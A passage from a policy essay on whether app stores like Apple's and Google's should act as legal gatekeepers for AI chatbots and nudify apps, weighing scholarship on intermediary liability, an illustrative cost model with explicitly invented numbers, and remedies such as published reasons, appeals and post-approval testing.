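Zittrain summarises several gatekeeper roles that Kraakman distinguished. A "bouncer" turns people away on simple grounds, a "chaperone" watches and influences a client's conduct over a continuing relationship, and a "whistleblower" reports suspected misconduct to the authorities.

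App review mostly checks apps before they enter the store, which suits apps that keep working the same way. A chatbot needs ongoing supervision because its developer can change the model at any time. Apple did something like this with xAI during their negotiations over Grok. It could hardly do the same for every small developer, and a long relationship can make a supervisor too sympathetic to the company it oversees.

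Removing a chatbot also inconveniences more innocent people than removing a nudify app, because anyone who has not installed it yet loses access to homework help, translation and much else. Thorough supervision could be intrusive too, since the worst conversations are private and a store would have to either read them or rely on its own tests.

### Dangerous capabilities

Some frontier models might help a criminal break into a power company's computers or design a biological weapon. The argument for some kind of gatekeeper is strong for these models, because a fine after a disaster comes too late and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

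An app store is the wrong gatekeeper for dangerous AI models because neither a criminal nor a laboratory needs a phone app to misuse one. App reviewers also lack the expertise to measure a model's dangerous capabilities. A useful gatekeeper would have to control something the developer cannot get elsewhere, and for a frontier model that is more likely to be computing power than a place in the App Store.

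### Two equally harmful apps

The stores' incentives can lead to different decisions about apps that do the same harm. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a small photo editor and a popular chatbot each produce 1,000 nude pictures of real people a year, and the store knows this. For each app, there is a 5% chance that the public would find out the store had knowingly left it up, and the scandal would cost the store $20 million. The expected cost of leaving each app up is therefore $1 million.

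The photo editor sells $100,000 of subscriptions a year and pays the store 15%, while the chatbot sells $10 million and pays 30%. The chatbot's owner also has friends in government, and the store puts the chance that removing the chatbot would lead to a tariff or lawsuit costing $500 million at 1%.

| Expected cost to the store in a year | Photo editor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the app up | $1 million | $1 million |
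| Removing it: lost commission | $15,000 | $3 million |
| Removing it: possible government retaliation | None | $5 million |
| Removing it: total | $15,000 | $8 million |
| Cheaper decision | Remove | Leave up |

The store removes the photo editor because doing so costs little, and keeps the chatbot because removing it would cost eight times the expected cost of a scandal. Neither decision requires anyone at the store to be corrupt.

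A single penalty of $25,000 would change neither decision. If a court counted every picture as a violation, as AB 621 might allow, 1,000 pictures would cost the store $25 million. A 40% chance of having to pay that would add $10 million to the expected cost of leaving the chatbot up, bringing it to $11 million. Removing the chatbot would cost $8 million, so the store would remove both apps.

A duty to publish reasons could have the same effect without a fine. Suppose the store had to announce that it had found the chatbot in breach of its rules and explain why it was keeping the app. If that raised the chance of a scandal from 5% to 50%, leaving the app up would cost $10 million, which is again more than removing it would cost.

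Both results depend on the risk of retaliation. If its probability were 3% instead of 1%, removing the chatbot would cost $18 million, and neither the penalty nor the publicity alone would be enough to change the decision. The two together would be just enough, because leaving the chatbot up would then cost $20 million.

Fear of retaliation can also lead a store to remove a harmless app that officials dislike. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the government will impose the same $500 million cost on the store for keeping the app. Keeping it then has an expected cost of $5 million, while removing it costs almost nothing. Critics believe ICEBlock and Eyes Up were removed for this reason.

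The example leaves out the cheapest option, demanding changes while keeping the app, as Apple did with Grok. It also assumes that fines always make a store more careful, but Huang shows that this is not always true. If a government raises the fines for wrongdoers but catches fewer of them, it will also catch fewer of the gatekeepers who let them through. A store may then have less reason to look for nudify apps, even though their makers face higher fines.

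### The case for using the stores

Supporters value the stores' speed and their reach across borders. Apple, for example, removed Talkie worldwide without a court order. The three Democratic senators who wrote to Apple and Google in November also want them to "disrupt coordinated networks" of nudify apps, and the stores' records could help them do that.

Sherman, of UltraViolet, is among the strongest advocates of holding the stores responsible, but she doesn't trust them to act voluntarily. She calls Apple's new guidelines "the floor, not the ceiling" and wants attorneys general and legislators to force the companies to do more. Her position is close to Kraakman's, in that she sees the stores as useful because the law can put pressure on them.

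Legal scholars made similar arguments about internet providers before the App Store existed. Kreimer (2006) disagrees with these scholars but lists them in *Censorship by Proxy*. Jack Goldsmith argued that a country could control foreign content through the local companies that carry it. Neal Katyal thought internet providers would often be essential to preventing cybercrime, and Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner wanted to make them liable for it. Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley saw promise in controlling payment companies, an idea close to San Francisco's argument against Apple and Google.

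Joel Reidenberg gave the most principled reason for enforcing rules through intermediaries. He argued that states could not enforce "democratically chosen law" online or protect their citizens without intermediaries' help. This is a good defence of a store that enforces California's deepfake law, but not of Apple's ban on whatever it finds "creepy", because no legislature chose that rule.

Zittrain's history adds the practical argument that American governments were able to regulate most of the internet lightly because they could go through intermediaries to stop the worst online harms. He expected regulating through intermediaries to become harder as file-sharing software did away with central services, and predicted that regulators would turn to the software on people's own devices. He also saw consumers moving from open computers to devices that are easier to regulate, a year before Apple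 introduced the iPhone.

### The case against

Critics object that a store has no democratic mandate, decides in secret and can serve any government that gains power over it. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes the general problem. Governments used to regulate speakers directly, with fines or prison. Now they also press the companies that carry speech to regulate the speakers. The speaker loses the protection of a trial, and the company's own rules bind users without "due process and transparency".

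Balkin uses the term "collateral censorship" for cases where a government threatens one party to control what another says. A newspaper will often defend its own reporter because the reporter's work is its product. An internet company has much less reason to defend one of its millions of users, so it removes too much content.

Balkin also compares private blocking to prior restraint, in which people need official permission before they may publish. He writes mainly about social networks and other internet infrastructure, but the comparison fits app stores better. A social network usually lets people post first and removes material later, but Apple has to approve an iPhone app before anyone can download it from the App Store, and any delay hurts the developer.

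Kreimer explains why a company might remove even a customer who is probably profitable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lawful photo editor earns a store $15,000 a year, with a 1 in 2,000 chance that a court mistakes it for a nudify app and fines the store $25 million. The expected fine is $12,500, so the store gains $2,500 on average by keeping the app. A cautious company would still remove it, giving up the $2,500 as insurance against the fine.

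The same method can also serve good or bad ends. Kreimer describes how New York's attorney general got payment companies to stop serving offshore gambling sites, and how Pennsylvania state police persuaded a Canadian internet provider to suppress a message board that harshly criticised local officials. In both cases the authorities went to a company that had little to gain by resisting.

*A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) criticises Kraakman's approach for considering what misconduct a gatekeeper can prevent but paying little attention to the rights of the people it controls. A store could meet all four conditions and still treat honest developers badly. Kraakman's allowance for innocent third parties partly answers this criticism, but it treats harm to them as something that can be outweighed, which protects them less than a right would.

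Stores have removed too few nudify apps, whereas these critics' reasoning implies that they would remove too many apps. Incentives probably explain the difference. Kreimer and Balkin describe companies that governments have threatened with punishment, and until recently hardly anyone had threatened Apple or Google over nudify apps. Kreimer also assumes that each customer brings in little money, which is true of a small photo editor but not of a leading chatbot. Stronger legal duties could therefore make the stores remove lawful small apps while still negotiating with the developers of large ones, so the design of a duty matters at least as much as the size of the penalty.

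### Which remedies are worth their cost?

**Requiring stores to publish reasons for decisions on large apps** would address the secrecy around Grok, provided the requirement also covered decisions to keep an app. For apps with more than, say, ten million users, a store could publish the rule, the deadline it set and the outcome within a month of closing the case. There would be few such cases, so the paperwork would be light. The larger drawbacks are that some app owners would fight harder if they knew the result would be public, and that detailed reasons could help other developers evade detection.

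**A log of government requests** would help developers such as Joshua Aaron, who made ICEBlock, prove why a store removed their apps. Apple and Google would record who asked for what, on what legal basis, and how they responded. They might have to delay publishing entries that would reveal a criminal investigation, and some countries might forbid them to publish any. Officials could switch to vague hints that nobody logs, and the log would omit apps that a store removed before anyone asked. It is still worth having because it would take little effort to keep.

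**Graduated penalties short of removal** would suit a product such as X, where only one feature is at fault. Until the developer fixes the problem, a store could stop selling subscriptions that unlock the feature, refuse the app's advertisements or leave the app out of search results. In the invented example, a penalty on the chatbot that cost the store $500,000 would be worth imposing even without a new law, because leaving the app alone costs $1 million. But stores might then never impose anything harsher on apps with powerful owners, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a drop in search results. Stores should therefore publish their scale of penalties and disclose when they apply one.

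**Independent appeals** would help developers like Parler, which could appeal only to a board that had helped decide its case. Apple's figures from 2021 imply about 40,000 rejections a week. If 1% of those went to an outside body at $500 each (both figures are invented for illustration), appeals would cost about $10 million a year. Apple could afford that, but delays might be a bigger problem than the money.

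Independent oversight is also hard to achieve when the company pays for it. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, recounts that after Facebook set up an oversight board, critics founded a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" to demand more independence and transparency. An appeals process open only to developers would do nothing for people harmed by an app. A woman whose classmates used a nudify app on photos of her should be able to challenge a store's decision to keep the app.

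**Checks after approval** would do the most against nudify apps, because a simple test exposes many of them and others change after review. If a store had 10,000 AI image apps and spent an hour testing each one four times a year, the work would take 40,000 hours a year, or about 22 full-time testers. These figures are invented, but even ten times as many testers would be a small expense for Apple or Google. The testers would need phones and accounts that developers cannot recognise, and legal protection for making test images. Appel notes that researchers have asked for similar protection when they study AI models.

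AlMulla and colleagues suggest that stores could also award a certification badge to generative AI apps that meet safety standards. A badge might reward careful developers, but it could mislead parents if the developer changed the model after certification. It would have to expire unless the app kept passing tests, so its value would depend on those tests.

**Statutory duties on the model's developer** would address the misuse of xAI's model through other companies' apps, a problem that Apple's negotiations over Grok did not solve. A law could require the developer to test a model before release, apply safeguards to every service that uses it and report serious incidents. These duties would cover websites and APIs as well as apps. They are also the only remedy here that could do much about dangerous capabilities, but only if they also cover models a laboratory uses internally.

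These duties would cost more than the other remedies. A government would need its own experts, and a small company might struggle to pay for tests that a large laboratory can easily afford. The duties would also come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so Apple and Google would still have to find the nudify apps that run on them.
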